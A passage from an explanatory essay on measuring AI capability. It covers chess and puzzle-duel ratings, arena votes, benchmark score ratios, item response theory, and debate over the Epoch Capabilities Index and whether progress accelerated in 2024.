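*CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026), a report on a family of chess-playing neural networks, shows how much the pool of opponents can affect the ratings of real systems. Badanin first rated each network by its games against one opponent, the chess engine Stockfish, limited to a rating of 2000. At that setting, Stockfish plays strong moves mixed with deliberate mistakes. He then fitted Bradley-Terry strengths to all 64,746 games among 20 players, keeping Stockfish's rating fixed at 2000.

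| Player | Rating from games against Stockfish | Rating from all games |
|---|---|---|
| Matilda | 3009 | 2674 |
| Otter | 2021 | 1972 |
| ChessLFM with search | 2001 | 1969 |
| CHSM8-player-base | 1890 | 2006 |
| Maia-2 blitz | 1657 | 1814 |

Badanin's own three models in the pool rose by about 115 points each. In the first column, his CHSM8-player-base is 111 points below ChessLFM with search, which implies a score of about 35% against it, but it scored 57.5%. It also won its match against Otter, with 56.1%. The ratings from all games predict about 55% for each match.

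The change is even larger as a multiple, with Matilda about 330 times as strong as the limited Stockfish by the first rating and about 48 times as strong by the second. Part of the problem is that such a one-sided match provides little information. A rating of 3009 corresponds to dropping 3 points in 1,000 games, and if Matilda had dropped only 2, its rating would have been 3079.

The ratings in the second column aren't final either. The other developers' models never played each other, so they can be compared only through their games against Stockfish and Badanin's models, and a different schedule could have changed the ratings again. Badanin warns that one number per model cannot represent the cycles that remain, and he considers the ranking more reliable than the ratings. The top of the ranking did stay the same.

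### The form of the contest

The ratio of strength between two players depends on what counts as one contest. Suppose A beats B in 60% of games, with no draws, so the odds are 1.5 to 1. If they play a nine-game match, won by whoever wins more games, A's chance of winning rises to 73%, or odds of 2.75 to 1. Neither player has improved, but luck tends to even out over more games.

| Contest | A's chance of winning | Odds | Equivalent rating gap |
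|---|---|---|---|
| One game | 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 70 |
| Best of 3 | 65% | 1.84 to 1 | 106 |
| Best of 9 | 73% | 2.75 to 1 | 176 |
| Best of 25 | 85% | 5.5 to 1 | 296 |

"A is 1.5 times as strong as B" and "A is 5.5 times as strong as B" are therefore both correct, for different contests.

The product rule can't hold exactly for both games and matches, so strengths that fit the games perfectly fit the matches only approximately. If B has the same 1.5-to-1 odds over a third player, C, and the rule holds for single games, A's odds over C are 2.25 to 1 per game. That gives A about 8.2-to-1 odds in a best-of-nine match. Multiplying A's match odds over B by B's match odds over C gives only 2.75 × 2.75, or about 7.6.

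Luck within a game has the opposite effect. If a coin toss decides half of all rounds and skill decides the rest, even a player who wins every round decided by skill wins only 75% overall, so nobody can be more than three times as strong as anybody else. This cap also breaks the product rule. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the rule requires odds of about 5.4 to 1 for A over C, but the odds in this game can't exceed 3 to 1. Backgammon and poker contain more luck than chess, so a few hands or games understate a difference in skill that a long session would reveal.

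Draws similarly pull the odds towards even, and the effect grows as they become more common. Suppose A and B play 100 games, and A wins 9, B wins 1 and they draw 90. If each draw counts as half a point for each player, A scores 54 points to B's 46, so the odds are 1.17 to 1 and the rating gap is 28 points. If we count only the decisive games, the odds are 9 to 1 and the rating gap is 382 points.

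Two players who both play a game perfectly are equally strong at it, however much they differ elsewhere. Anyone who has learned noughts and crosses properly, for example, draws every game against the most powerful computer. Top-level chess may be approaching the same point. The best engines draw so often from the normal starting position that organisers of engine tournaments start games from positions that favour one side, and let each engine play both sides. This produces decisive games and therefore usable odds, but the odds are for playing out unbalanced positions that the engines would rarely have reached by themselves.

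The best chess engines no longer lose to people. If an engine wins every game of a match, the estimated odds are infinite, and so is the rating gap. Bertrand and colleagues need a special procedure for such results. A run of 1,000 straight wins fits any true score above about 99.7%, so it supports odds of at least 330 to 1 but sets no upper limit. "Infinitely many times stronger" would still be a strange description of the chess. A person usually loses to an engine by making a clear mistake, which the engine hardly ever does. Avoiding mistakes is a large part of playing well, but a modest advantage in the quality of the moves is enough to win every game.

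Language models also compete directly. In *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026), two models take turns setting each other puzzles. Each puzzle is a short computer program that checks a proposed answer. The model that sets a puzzle must also supply a correct answer, or its opponent scores. If the setter's answer is correct and the opponent fails, the setter scores. If both answers are correct, neither model scores. After 14 rounds, the model with more points wins the duel.

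Of the 18 models in the tournament, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 came first with a rating of 1746, and GPT-5.5 came second with 1445. The gap of about 300 points corresponds to odds of 5.7 to 1 in GPT-5.4's favor. But GPT-5.5 scores slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on two well-known sets of expert questions. The two models also solved similar shares of the valid puzzles their opponents set, 98.9% for GPT-5.4 and 97.6% for GPT-5.5.

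GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 differ mainly in setting puzzles. GPT-5.4 stumped its opponent in 60% of the rounds in which it set the puzzle, compared with 38% for GPT-5.5. Strong models solve most of the puzzles they are given, so few rounds are won by solving, and Henniger and Poesia found that ranking the models by puzzle-setting alone gives almost the same order as ranking them by duels. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 had the fifth-best rate of solving puzzles but came fourteenth in the ratings.

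GPT-5.4's lead over GPT-5.5 at the top of the ratings is unlikely to be due to chance, because it held in 97% of the simulated tournaments that Henniger and Poesia made by resampling their duels. The size of the lead is much less certain, since the 95% interval for GPT-5.4's rating alone runs from 1628 to 1959. Overall, the duel ratings rank models in much the same order as ordinary tests do. "GPT-5.4 is 5.7 times as strong as GPT-5.5" is a reasonable estimate for these puzzle duels, but there is no reason to expect the same multiple elsewhere.

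### When people are the judges

The best-known ratings of language models come from public arenas. On Chatbot Arena, which the research organisation LMSYS ran in 2023 and 2024, a visitor types a request and gets answers from two anonymous models side by side. The visitor votes for the left answer, the right answer, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. The Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into ratings, as though each comparison were a game.

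A 100-point gap means an expected score of 64%, as in chess, but the score depends on how ties are counted. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) rated the models on Chatbot Arena and counted a vote of "tie" or "both are bad" as half a win for each side. These two options made up about 36% of all votes. At that rate, a model with a 100-point lead gets about 46% of the votes and its opponent gets 18%. The leader's odds are 1.78 to 1 by score, but 2.5 to 1 among people who chose a side. If an arena dropped ties, the same votes would produce a gap of about 160 points.

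Neither figure measures how much better the preferred answer is. If every voter finds one model's answers very slightly better and votes for them, that model wins every comparison, and its estimated strength is infinite. A model that gives brilliant answers to half of all requests and poor answers to the rest might win only half of its comparisons.

Voters can also create a cycle as a group even when each voter's ranking is consistent. Suppose a third of them rank three models A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B by 2 to 1, B beats C by 2 to 1 and C beats A by 2 to 1. The three models get equal ratings, which don't show the disagreement.

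#### Anchors

Only differences between ratings affect the predictions, so somebody has to fix one point on the scale. Chen and colleagues gave 1000 points to gpt-4-0613, a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. Henniger and Poesia gave 1000 to Claude Haiku 4.5 because its name came first in alphabetical order. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) rates models from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, on a scale where the average model has 1000 points.

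The average rating of a pool is a poor anchor for tracking progress. Suppose a pool contains three models rated 900, 1000 and 1100, and a new model joins at 1400, 300 points above the best of them. The average rises to 1100. Setting it back to 1000 takes 100 points off every model, including the three that haven't changed. Anchoring the scale to one fixed model would have kept the old ratings the same.

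A fixed anchor sets the zero point of the scale, but the gaps between ratings still depend on who votes and what they ask. If an arena attracts many easy requests that any decent model can answer, ties become more common and all the gaps shrink, as they do in a game with more luck.

#### Style

Zilinskas and colleagues studied 137,293 votes on Compar:IA in which a French-speaking user picked a winner. They wanted to know how far the presentation of an answer accounts for its success. Their method adds terms to the usual formula:

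log-odds of A over B = (rating of A − rating of B) + effects of the differences in style

Here the ratings are in natural log-odds, and the style differences include bold text, lists, headings, length and variety of vocabulary. The fitted ratings estimate how the models would compare if their answers were alike in these respects. Chatbot Arena's operators introduced a similar adjustment for length and formatting in 2024.

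Among formatting features, bold text had the strongest association with winning. An increase of one standard deviation in the difference in bold text went with 19% higher odds of winning, or about 30 rating points, when the analysis included only formatting. When it also included length and language, the increase went with 11% higher odds, or about 18 points. A more varied vocabulary went with 17% higher odds, or about 27 points.

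Many models have nearly equal ratings, so even these amounts, which are small beside a 400-point scale, can change the rankings. With the full adjustment, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats its answers heavily, fell 48 places. Adjusting for formatting alone moved Mistral's mistral-large-2512 from 3rd to 24th.

Adjusting for style can remove real quality along with decoration, since a longer answer may win because it is more complete, and a list may make instructions easier to follow. The adjusted ranking is therefore not necessarily the true one. Zilinskas and colleagues compared both rankings with outside tests and found no evidence that adjusting for style makes an arena a better measure of capability. They recommend publishing the two side by side. Anyone claiming that one model is "twice as strong" as another would therefore also need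 to say whether the comparison holds style equal.

#### Sampling and close votes

An arena's operators decide which models meet and how often, and they change these frequencies as models come and go. Chen and colleagues cite 2025 work by Singh and others, which found that the rankings are sensitive to which models the platform samples and how. This can happen because real votes don't follow the product rule exactly. If they did, more games against one opponent would make a rating more precise without pushing it in either direction. Instead, a model that happens to do especially well against one opponent gets a higher rating if it meets that opponent often.

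Chen and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Huang and others, which found that dropping a handful of votes can change which model ranks first. For example, if two models meet 1,000 times and the votes split 503 to 497, the leader is 2 rating points ahead. Removing seven of the leader's winning votes reverses the order. This matters to a company that wants to advertise first place, but it barely affects a claim that one model is "N times" stronger, because the estimated ratio of strengths is almost exactly 1 either way.

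### Voters whose standards rise

Users often complain that a chatbot has become worse. The company may have changed the model, or the users may have come to expect more. Chen and colleagues separated these explanations using Chatbot Arena's public record of votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only comparisons between two models that stayed fixed, either dated versions published by the company or finished models that anyone could download, which left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs. Voters didn't know which models they were judging, so reputation couldn't influence them.

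When the same two unchanged models were compared over time, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an estimated 1.71 percentage points a month across all votes. The share averaged 17.1%. In 2024, which supplied 92% of the votes, the rise was 1.91 points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The main alternative explanation is that people began to ask harder questions. Chen and colleagues adjusted for the language, subject and difficulty of the requests, and the rise barely changed, at 1.57 to 1.63 points a month. It was still 1.30 points a month on easy, single-question requests in English. The replacement of old voters by new ones doesn't fully explain the rise either. When Chen and colleagues compared each voter's own votes over time, the rise was 1.90 points a month. People who arrived later were also already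 harsher in their first recorded vote.

Choices between two answers were much steadier. Among people who picked a winner, the higher-rated model won about two thirds of the votes, and this share showed no trend in 2024 (0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13). The evidence for 2023 is weaker. The share fell by as much as 9.4 points during the first months, when few people voted and they compared a small set of early models, and then levelled off from December.

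Meanwhile the models improved a great deal. Their average rating in each month's comparisons rose from 823 to 1067. Chen and colleagues calculate that a model drawn from the August 2024 comparisons would have an expected score of about 78% against one from May 2023, or odds of roughly 3.5 to 1. Yet voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of all comparisons at the start and 20.6% at the end.

Ratings can't directly measure a rise in voters' standards. If voters demand more of every model but still prefer the same answers, the odds between models stay the same. The rating gap can still shrink, though, if the arena counts "both are bad" as half a win for each side. If one model keeps winning two thirds of the decisive votes against another, but decisive votes fall from 70% to 56% of the total, its lead shrinks from about 83 points to 65.

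Anyone who relies on satisfaction alone has the reverse problem. They would have seen no improvement on Chatbot Arena during more than a year of progress, and a company that tracked a single unchanged model would have concluded that it was getting worse. Chen and colleagues show that unchanged models can also be used to correct for this. To adjust each model's results, they estimated the monthly shift in standards from pairs that didn't include that model, then subtracted it. Across 18 frequently judged models, this cut the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

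The study can't establish why voters became harsher. They may have raised the standard an answer had to meet, or they may have read more closely and noticed more faults. The average quality of the models on the site also rose at an almost constant rate, so the data can't separate the effect of seeing better models from the effect of anything else that increased over the same months. Chen and colleagues suggest separating them with an experiment in which people see stronger or weaker AI, then rate the same saved answers.

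## Percentage scores and capability indexes

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a set way of marking the answers. It needs no opponents or voters, and a model's score is usually the percentage of tasks it solves. Because tasks are countable, the ratio of two scores on the same benchmark is exact. But one pair of scores gives several ratios, and all of them depend on which tasks the benchmark includes. Researchers combine many benchmarks into capability indexes partly to avoid that dependence. They must assume a formula linking ability to scores, and the size of every gap on the index depends on that formula.

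### Several multiples from one pair of scores

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025, and its later model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July 2026.

| Comparison | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 92.5 / 3.0 | 31 times as many |
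| Tasks failed | 97.0 / 7.5 | 13 times fewer |
| Odds of success | (92.5 / 7.5) / (3.0 / 97.0) | 400 times as high |

The third multiple is the product of the first two. In the Elo formula it would be a gap of about 1,040 points.

The later model gives 31 times as many solutions to someone who needs puzzles solved, and leaves a thirteenth of the work for someone who has to redo the failures by hand. Small changes in the scores can change these multiples a lot. If o3 had scored 2%, one point lower, GPT-5.6 Sol would have solved 46 times as many tasks, with 600 times the odds of success, and the multiple for failures would still be 13. If GPT-5.6 Sol had scored three points higher, the multiple for failures would have risen from 13 to 22, and the multiple for tasks solved only from 31 to 32.

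A perfect score is only 1.08 times 92.5%, so no later model can repeat the 31-fold gain. Slower growth in scores near 100% is therefore not evidence that the models are improving more slowly.

### Floors, ceilings and the choice of tasks

A score of zero rarely means that a system has no ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out that OpenAI's first GPT and its much better successor, GPT-2, would both get 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. At the other end of the scale, o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

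On multiple-choice tests the floor is higher than zero. With four options, guessing gives 25%, so a rise from 30% to 60% is more than a doubling. Mistakes in the answer key can also put the ceiling below 100%. A common correction is

corrected score = (raw score − guessing score) / (highest possible score − guessing score)

With a ceiling of 100%, the two scores become 6.7% and 46.7%, a sevenfold rise.

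The choice of tasks affects the comparison even without guessing or errors. If model A solves 10 of 100 tasks and model B solves 30, B's score is 3 times A's. Adding 100 tasks that are trivial for both raises the scores to 55% and 65%, and the ratio falls to about 1.2. Adding 100 tasks that are impossible for both lowers the scores to 5% and 15%, which leaves the ratio at 3 but halves the gap from 20 percentage points to 10.

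| Test | A's score | B's score | Ratio of tasks solved | Ratio of failures | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 100 tasks | 10% | 30% | 3.0 | 1.29 | 3.9 |
| With 100 trivial tasks added | 55% | 65% | 1.2 | 1.29 | 1.5 |
| With 100 impossible tasks added | 5% | 15% | 3.0 | 1.12 | 3.4 |

The extra tasks provide no evidence about which model is better, yet they change two of the three multiples each time. A designer could make the ratio of tasks solved infinite by leaving out every task the older model can solve.

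### Item response theory

Psychologists developed item response theory, which estimates abilities and difficulties together, for exams in which candidates may face different questions. In the simplest version, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, each test-taker has an ability C and each question has a difficulty D:

P(correct answer) = σ(C − D)

The symbol σ stands for the logistic curve, so a test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. This is the Elo formula in other units, with the question as the opponent. The odds of a correct answer are e^(C − D), which is e^C divided by e^D. For two AI models with abilities C₁ and C₂, the ratio of their odds on the same question is

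e^(C₁ − D) / e^(C₂ − D) = e^(C₁ − C₂)

The difficulty cancels. A model that is one unit more able than another has 2.72 times the odds on every question, easy or hard:

| Difficulty of question | Chance with ability 0 | Chance with ability 1 | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 88% | 95% | 2.72 |
| 0 | 50% | 73% | 2.72 |
| 2 | 12% | 27% | 2.72 |

If the Rasch model holds, "ten times the odds" therefore has one meaning for the whole test.

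In practice, some questions separate strong test-takers from weak ones more sharply than others. The two-parameter version of the theory adds a discrimination α for each question:

P(correct answer) = σ(α(C − D))

The ratio of odds is now e^(α(C₁ − C₂)), which depends on the question's discrimination, α. For two models one unit apart, the ratio is 1.65 on a question with a discrimination of 0.5 and 7.39 on one with a discrimination of 2. One model is still more able than the other, but how many times higher its odds are varies with the question.

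Real scores show the same thing. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tested both Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting (August 2025) on two mathematics benchmarks. One of them, OTIS Mock AIME, imitates a competition for strong school pupils.

| Benchmark | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | Ratio of tasks solved | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
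| OTIS Mock AIME | 7% | 87% | 12 | 89 |
| FrontierMath, tiers 1 to 3 | 1% | 25% | 25 | 33 |

GPT-5's advantage is larger on FrontierMath by one measure but larger on OTIS by the other. The scores are rounded to whole percentages, so the true value of the ratio of 25 could be anywhere from about 16 to 51, but rounding can't account for the difference between the two ratios of odds.

Gaps in ability can still be compared with each other. On a given question, the log-odds of a correct answer rise by α times the gain in ability, so α cancels when one gain is divided by another. If model B's lead over A is twice C's lead over B, it is twice as large in log-odds on every question. The two-parameter version therefore gives an interval scale, although the same gap in ability no longer gives the same odds ratio on every question.

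The two-parameter item response model defines ability differently from a percentage score. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) notes that two models with equal accuracy can get different ability estimates if they fail on questions with different discriminations. On a test with four questions of discrimination 0.5 and four of discrimination 2, a model that solves only the first four and a model that solves only the last four both score 50%. Their ability estimates differ because the estimate depends on the total discrimination of the questions each model got right, which is 2 for the first and 8 for the second.

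### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each AI model a single score fitted to its results on many benchmarks, 41 of them in Epoch AI's description. Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, set out the method. They apply the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the AI model's capability, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. A benchmark with tasks of very mixed difficulty has a shallow slope, because models of widely different ability each solve some of them. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores.

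The version in the paper uses 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Overlap makes up for the missing scores: if some models were tested on both an old benchmark and a new one, their results show how much harder the new one is, so models tested on only one of the two can still be compared. Without any overlap, there would be no way to tell how far apart the old and new models are.

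The zero of this scale is a convention, as it is for Elo ratings. The unit is also a convention, because dividing every C and D by some number and multiplying every α by the same number leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues fix both by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On the public version of the index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

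On the ECI scale, GPT-5's score of 150 is 15% higher than the other model's 130. In the paper's units, the same two models have capabilities of about 2.65 and 1.81, which makes GPT-5 46% higher. The percentage depends on the choice of scale, so neither figure describes the models. Epoch says that absolute ECI values mean nothing in isolation.

Ratios of gains, however, pass the invariance test, provided that a point represents the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a score of 167 in September 2026, 17 points above GPT-5, which is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The later gain was therefore 0.85 times the earlier one. In the paper's units, the gains would be about 0.71 and 0.84, and their ratio is again 0.85.

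Even then, the estimates have errors. Epoch refits the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's score can change even when the model hasn't. The two anchors have no error bars because Epoch fixed their values by definition, and the uncertainty falls on all the other scores. GPT-4, for example, scores 125.8, with an interval from 114.6 to 132.7.

### "90% faster since April 2024"

The top ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the acceleration at 90%. Ho and colleagues had found that the rate changed in the same month, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, or 1.95 times the earlier rate.

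Like the 0.85 figure, the claim is a comparison of gains, so it needs only an interval scale. Epoch tells readers that the slope of the index means nothing by itself, but that a change in slope indicates faster or slower progress.

Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting acceleration on simulated histories in which progress never sped up, and it reported an acceleration in 38% of them on average. The real data came close to their threshold, a doubling of the rate of progress, but didn't reach it. They recommend treating a reported acceleration as a reason to look for further evidence.

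The earlier rate is also less certain. Epoch extended its data back to December 2021 and warns readers to be cautious with estimates from before 2023. GLaM, a Google model from December 2021, has a score of 109, with an interval from 89 to 116. A straight line from GLaM to GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 rises by 7.9 points a year. The line would rise by 4.8 points a year if GLaM's true score were 116, and by 16.4 if it were 89, in which case there would be no acceleration. Epoch fits its trend to all the leading models, so a single score affects it less. The acceleration doesn't depend entirely on these older models, since Ho and colleagues got their 1.95 from data starting in 2023. Adding the older results lowered that figure to about 1.7.

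The strongest evidence is in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which compared how well eight kinds of trend predicted later results on four measures. On three of the measures (the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks), a single straight line did badly. METR is a research organisation that tests AI models. Two separate lines did best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The result held when Epoch drew a smooth line between releases, so more frequent releases don't explain it.

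The "90%" figure comes from dividing the data by date. Epoch AI later divided the data by type of model and found gains of 14 points a year for the leading reasoning models and 6 for the others, which would be about 130% faster. According to Epoch's report, several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the data don't establish a precise growth rate.

### Where the intervals come from

A rate of 15 points a year is 90% faster progress only if all points are the same size. Nobody has measured the size of a point independently. It comes from the link function, which is the curve assumed to relate the gap C − D to the score.

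The logistic curve is a convention. Ho and colleagues also tried a clipped line, on which the score rises in proportion to capability until it reaches 100%. The table compares the sizes of the same improvements on the curve and on the line, with the first improvement set to 1 in each case.

| Improvement in score | Size with the logistic curve | Size with the clipped line |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 73% | 1 | 1 |
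| 73% to 88% | 1 | 0.65 |
| 88% to 95% | 1 | 0.31 |

The logistic curve and the clipped line fitted the data about equally well, accounting for 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation in scores. In chess, upsets in lopsided games helped to decide between two such curves, but benchmark scores close to 0% or 100% are too noisy to do the same.

This matters less than the table suggests, because a model near the ceiling of one benchmark is usually in the middle of a harder one, where the two curves nearly agree. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, the most thorough criticism of the ECI's intervals, Lewis (2026) accepts that using another common curve would not change the broad picture.

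He objects mainly to a stronger assumption, that benchmarks' curves differ only in position and steepness. If each benchmark could have any rising curve, somebody could stretch the top half of the capability scale, redraw every curve to match, and predict exactly the same scores. The stretched scale would show faster recent progress, and no benchmark result could rule it out. Mokken scaling, a statistical method for data of this kind, assumes only that more capable test-takers do better, so it can rank them but can't measure the distances between them.

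Epoch's other checks don't address this problem, because all the benchmarks still share one shape of curve in every check. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random, the average rate of progress stayed near 0.55 units a year and was between 0.43 and 0.64 in 95% of the trials. Anchoring the scale to a different benchmark changed little. Models scored 0.12 units higher on benchmarks for which AI companies publish their own results than on benchmarks the companies ignore. That gap equals less than three months of progress, and chance could explain it. These results are good evidence that no single benchmark drives the index and that companies haven't badly distorted it.

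Epoch offers an outside standard for the intervals, saying that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. But in one comparison, Ho and colleagues put the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about 1.0, even though many people found the second step less impressive. They suggest that people had got used to improvement through the many releases in between, or that sparse early data made GPT-3's score inaccurate. Lewis argues that the formula produces the intervals, so there was never a reason to expect them to match people's impressions.

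### Michell's objection and the Rasch reply

An old dispute in psychology underlies this. Joel Michell objects that his fellow psychologists assume abilities are quantities when they choose a statistical model, and then treat the model's output as a measurement. In his view, whether an ability has equal units is an empirical question that a good curve fit doesn't settle.

He supports this with a paradox. If ten questions discriminated perfectly, every model above a certain ability would answer a given question correctly and every model below it would fail. A model that passed all ten would be better than one that passed nine, but the results would give only the order of the thresholds, not the distances between them. With less perfect questions, success rates vary smoothly and the theory does produce intervals. The intervals therefore depend on the imperfections, and it is odd that better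 questions would make them disappear.

Lewis thinks the paradox may have an answer. A pass or fail on a sharp threshold gives very little information, less than a success rate of 70%, so the sharp question may not be the better measure. Chess ratings likewise need some upsets to show how far apart two players are. This reasoning works if the variation comes from the ability itself, as when a player is stronger on some days, but not if it comes from badly worded questions.

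The most direct reply to Michell uses conjoint measurement, which R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey introduced in 1964. They showed that interval scales can be justified without laying anything end to end, from the order of results alone, when two factors combine to produce them. Here the factors would be ability and difficulty. One of the conditions involves three models and three tests:

- A does at least as well on test 2 as B does on test 1.
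- B does at least as well on test 3 as C does on test 2.
- Then A must do at least as well on test 3 as C does on test 1.

If success depends only on ability minus difficulty, the third line follows from adding the first two. Real results can break this rule, so it tests whether the quantities exist. When enough conditions of this kind hold, the two scales are fixed except for their zeros and a common unit. The Rasch model satisfies these conditions, so its defenders regard it as real measurement.

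The reply doesn't work for the ECI as it stands, because the benchmarks have unequal slopes. Suppose two benchmarks both have a difficulty of 0 but have slopes of 0.5 and 2. A model with a capability of 1 scores 62% on the first and 88% on the second, while one with a capability of −1 scores 38% and 12%. The second benchmark is easier than the first for the stronger model but harder for the weaker one, so difficulty isn't a single quantity that can be subtracted from capability.

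Epoch could try to assemble benchmarks with equal slopes. Lewis warns that choosing benchmarks because they fit the Rasch model and then citing the fit as evidence would be circular, so the selection would need a separate check. Even a successful Rasch scale would measure only the log-odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, which Lewis considers the wrong thing to measure.

### Could new tests have produced the 2024 acceleration?

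Lewis suggests that the acceleration may be partly an artefact of the tests. Many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, most of them in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Reasoning models, which arrived in the same year, are especially good at these tasks.

The argument is simplest for time horizons. About the easiest quarter of METR's tasks are very short software actions, and the rest are longer projects. A longer project is something like a chain of short actions that must all succeed. If a model's success rate on one action rises from 90% to 95%, its odds of success roughly double, from 9 to 19. The same improvement raises its chance of completing a chain of ten actions from 35% to 60%, which multiplies the odds by 2.8. Longer tasks therefore separate models more sharply. METR fits one curve per model across both sets of tasks, so a steadily improving model would appear to speed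 up as it moved from the short tasks to the long ones. Lewis finds that scores do start to climb faster at about 25%, where the short set ends.

The ECI gives each benchmark its own slope, so sharper tests alone shouldn't distort it in this way. For the ECI, Lewis argues that the meaning of "general capability" shifted towards reasoning as the mix of benchmarks changed. As a simplified example, suppose knowledge improves by 10 points a year throughout, while reasoning improves by 10 points a year until 2024 and by 30 afterwards. An index that weights the two equally would show the rate of progress doubling. If reasoning had a tenth of the weight, the rate would rise to 1.2 times its earlier level, and if it had nine tenths, to 2.8 times.

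His evidence is suggestive. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones on average, and about twice as steep without a fitting step that makes extreme slopes less extreme. The mathematics index, most of whose benchmarks are new, may bend less than the ECI. Epoch's fourth measure, WeirdML, shows no acceleration. It is a single benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, so its mix of tasks didn't change as the ECI's did, and its slope is fairly shallow.

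Lewis acknowledges that each of these facts has another explanation. The newer benchmarks may be sharper, in which case the formula allows for it and the capability estimates are right. Or the older ones may look shallow only because most of the models in the data score near the ceiling on them. He didn't refit the index on older or newer benchmarks alone, partly because he expected the smaller set to be too noisy to give a clear answer. Epoch points out that WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't targeted, and that it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

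If he is right, the ECI and the time horizons don't confirm each other. Two thermometers with the same fault would also agree.

Epoch published its report in April 2026, about four months before Lewis's essay, so it does not respond to him. It does concede something close to his point about the mix of tests. The three measures that accelerated all concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and companies can therefore train models intensively. Epoch says that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. The two accounts differ mainly in how they describe the same events. Epoch holds that models got better faster at certain things and the indexes recorded it, while Lewis thinks that calling this an acceleration of capability in general goes beyond the data. The narrower claim, that progress in mathematics and programming sped up in 2024,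 is much better supported than the general one, though the exact figure of 90% is not well supported.

### Scores, traits and capability

Lewis's argument applies to indexes in general. Two steps connect a score to what people care about. The first goes from the score to the trait that the test measures, and the second from that trait to capability in the ordinary sense. Both connections can be loose if the aim is only to rank. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 in a mathematics test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics. But it would be absurd to conclude that the first pupil is 50% better, because a claim about the size of a difference needs both connections to be nearly exact.

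His clearest example is football. A player's sprinting speed is on a ratio scale, and fast players tend to be better, but nobody would measure how much better Zinedine Zidane was than an average professional by dividing their speeds. The second step can also be nonlinear in different ways for different uses. For an autopilot, the last fraction of a percent of reliability may be all that matters. For scientific breakthroughs, a system that succeeds 1% of the time could change the world, and a rise to 20% might add less than the first 1%.

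The first problem arose earlier in school testing. Researchers combine tests for different ages into one scale, much as Epoch combines benchmarks, and their choice of method can determine whether children's progress appears to speed up or slow down with age.

A steady rise in C multiplies the odds of success on any one benchmark by a fixed factor each year. Benchmarks have different slopes, so this factor varies between them and doesn't give a growth rate for capability as a whole. One commenter under the essay thought the problem smaller than this, because a straight line on the ECI is the same as exponential growth in Bradley-Terry strength, which is correct for any one benchmark.

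Lewis accepts that people can often tell which of two gaps is larger without using a unit, as when they judge that the United States is further from North Korea in democracy than from Iceland. He also accepts that capability is closer to linear in the ECI than in, say, its 250th power. But he holds that intervals are useful only if they are almost exactly right.

That is too strict for some purposes, because when two gains differ greatly, the larger can remain larger even if points represent different amounts of capability on different parts of the scale. The ECI rose by about 12 points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1, and by about 4 from GPT-5 to Gemini 3 Pro. If a point above 150 represented twice as much capability as a point between 130 and 142, the first gain would still be larger, by 12 to 8. The statement that GPT-6 Astra's gain over GPT-5 was 0.85 of the previous one is less robust,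 because the later gain would be larger if its points represented a fifth more capability than the earlier ones.

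## Task length as a measure of capability

Capability indexes have no natural unit, so *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) uses human working time. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Durations are on a ratio scale, so "twice the horizon" means the same in minutes as in hours. But the ratio compares task lengths, and it can change with the success rate, the collection of tasks or the group of people chosen.

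### From human times to a horizon

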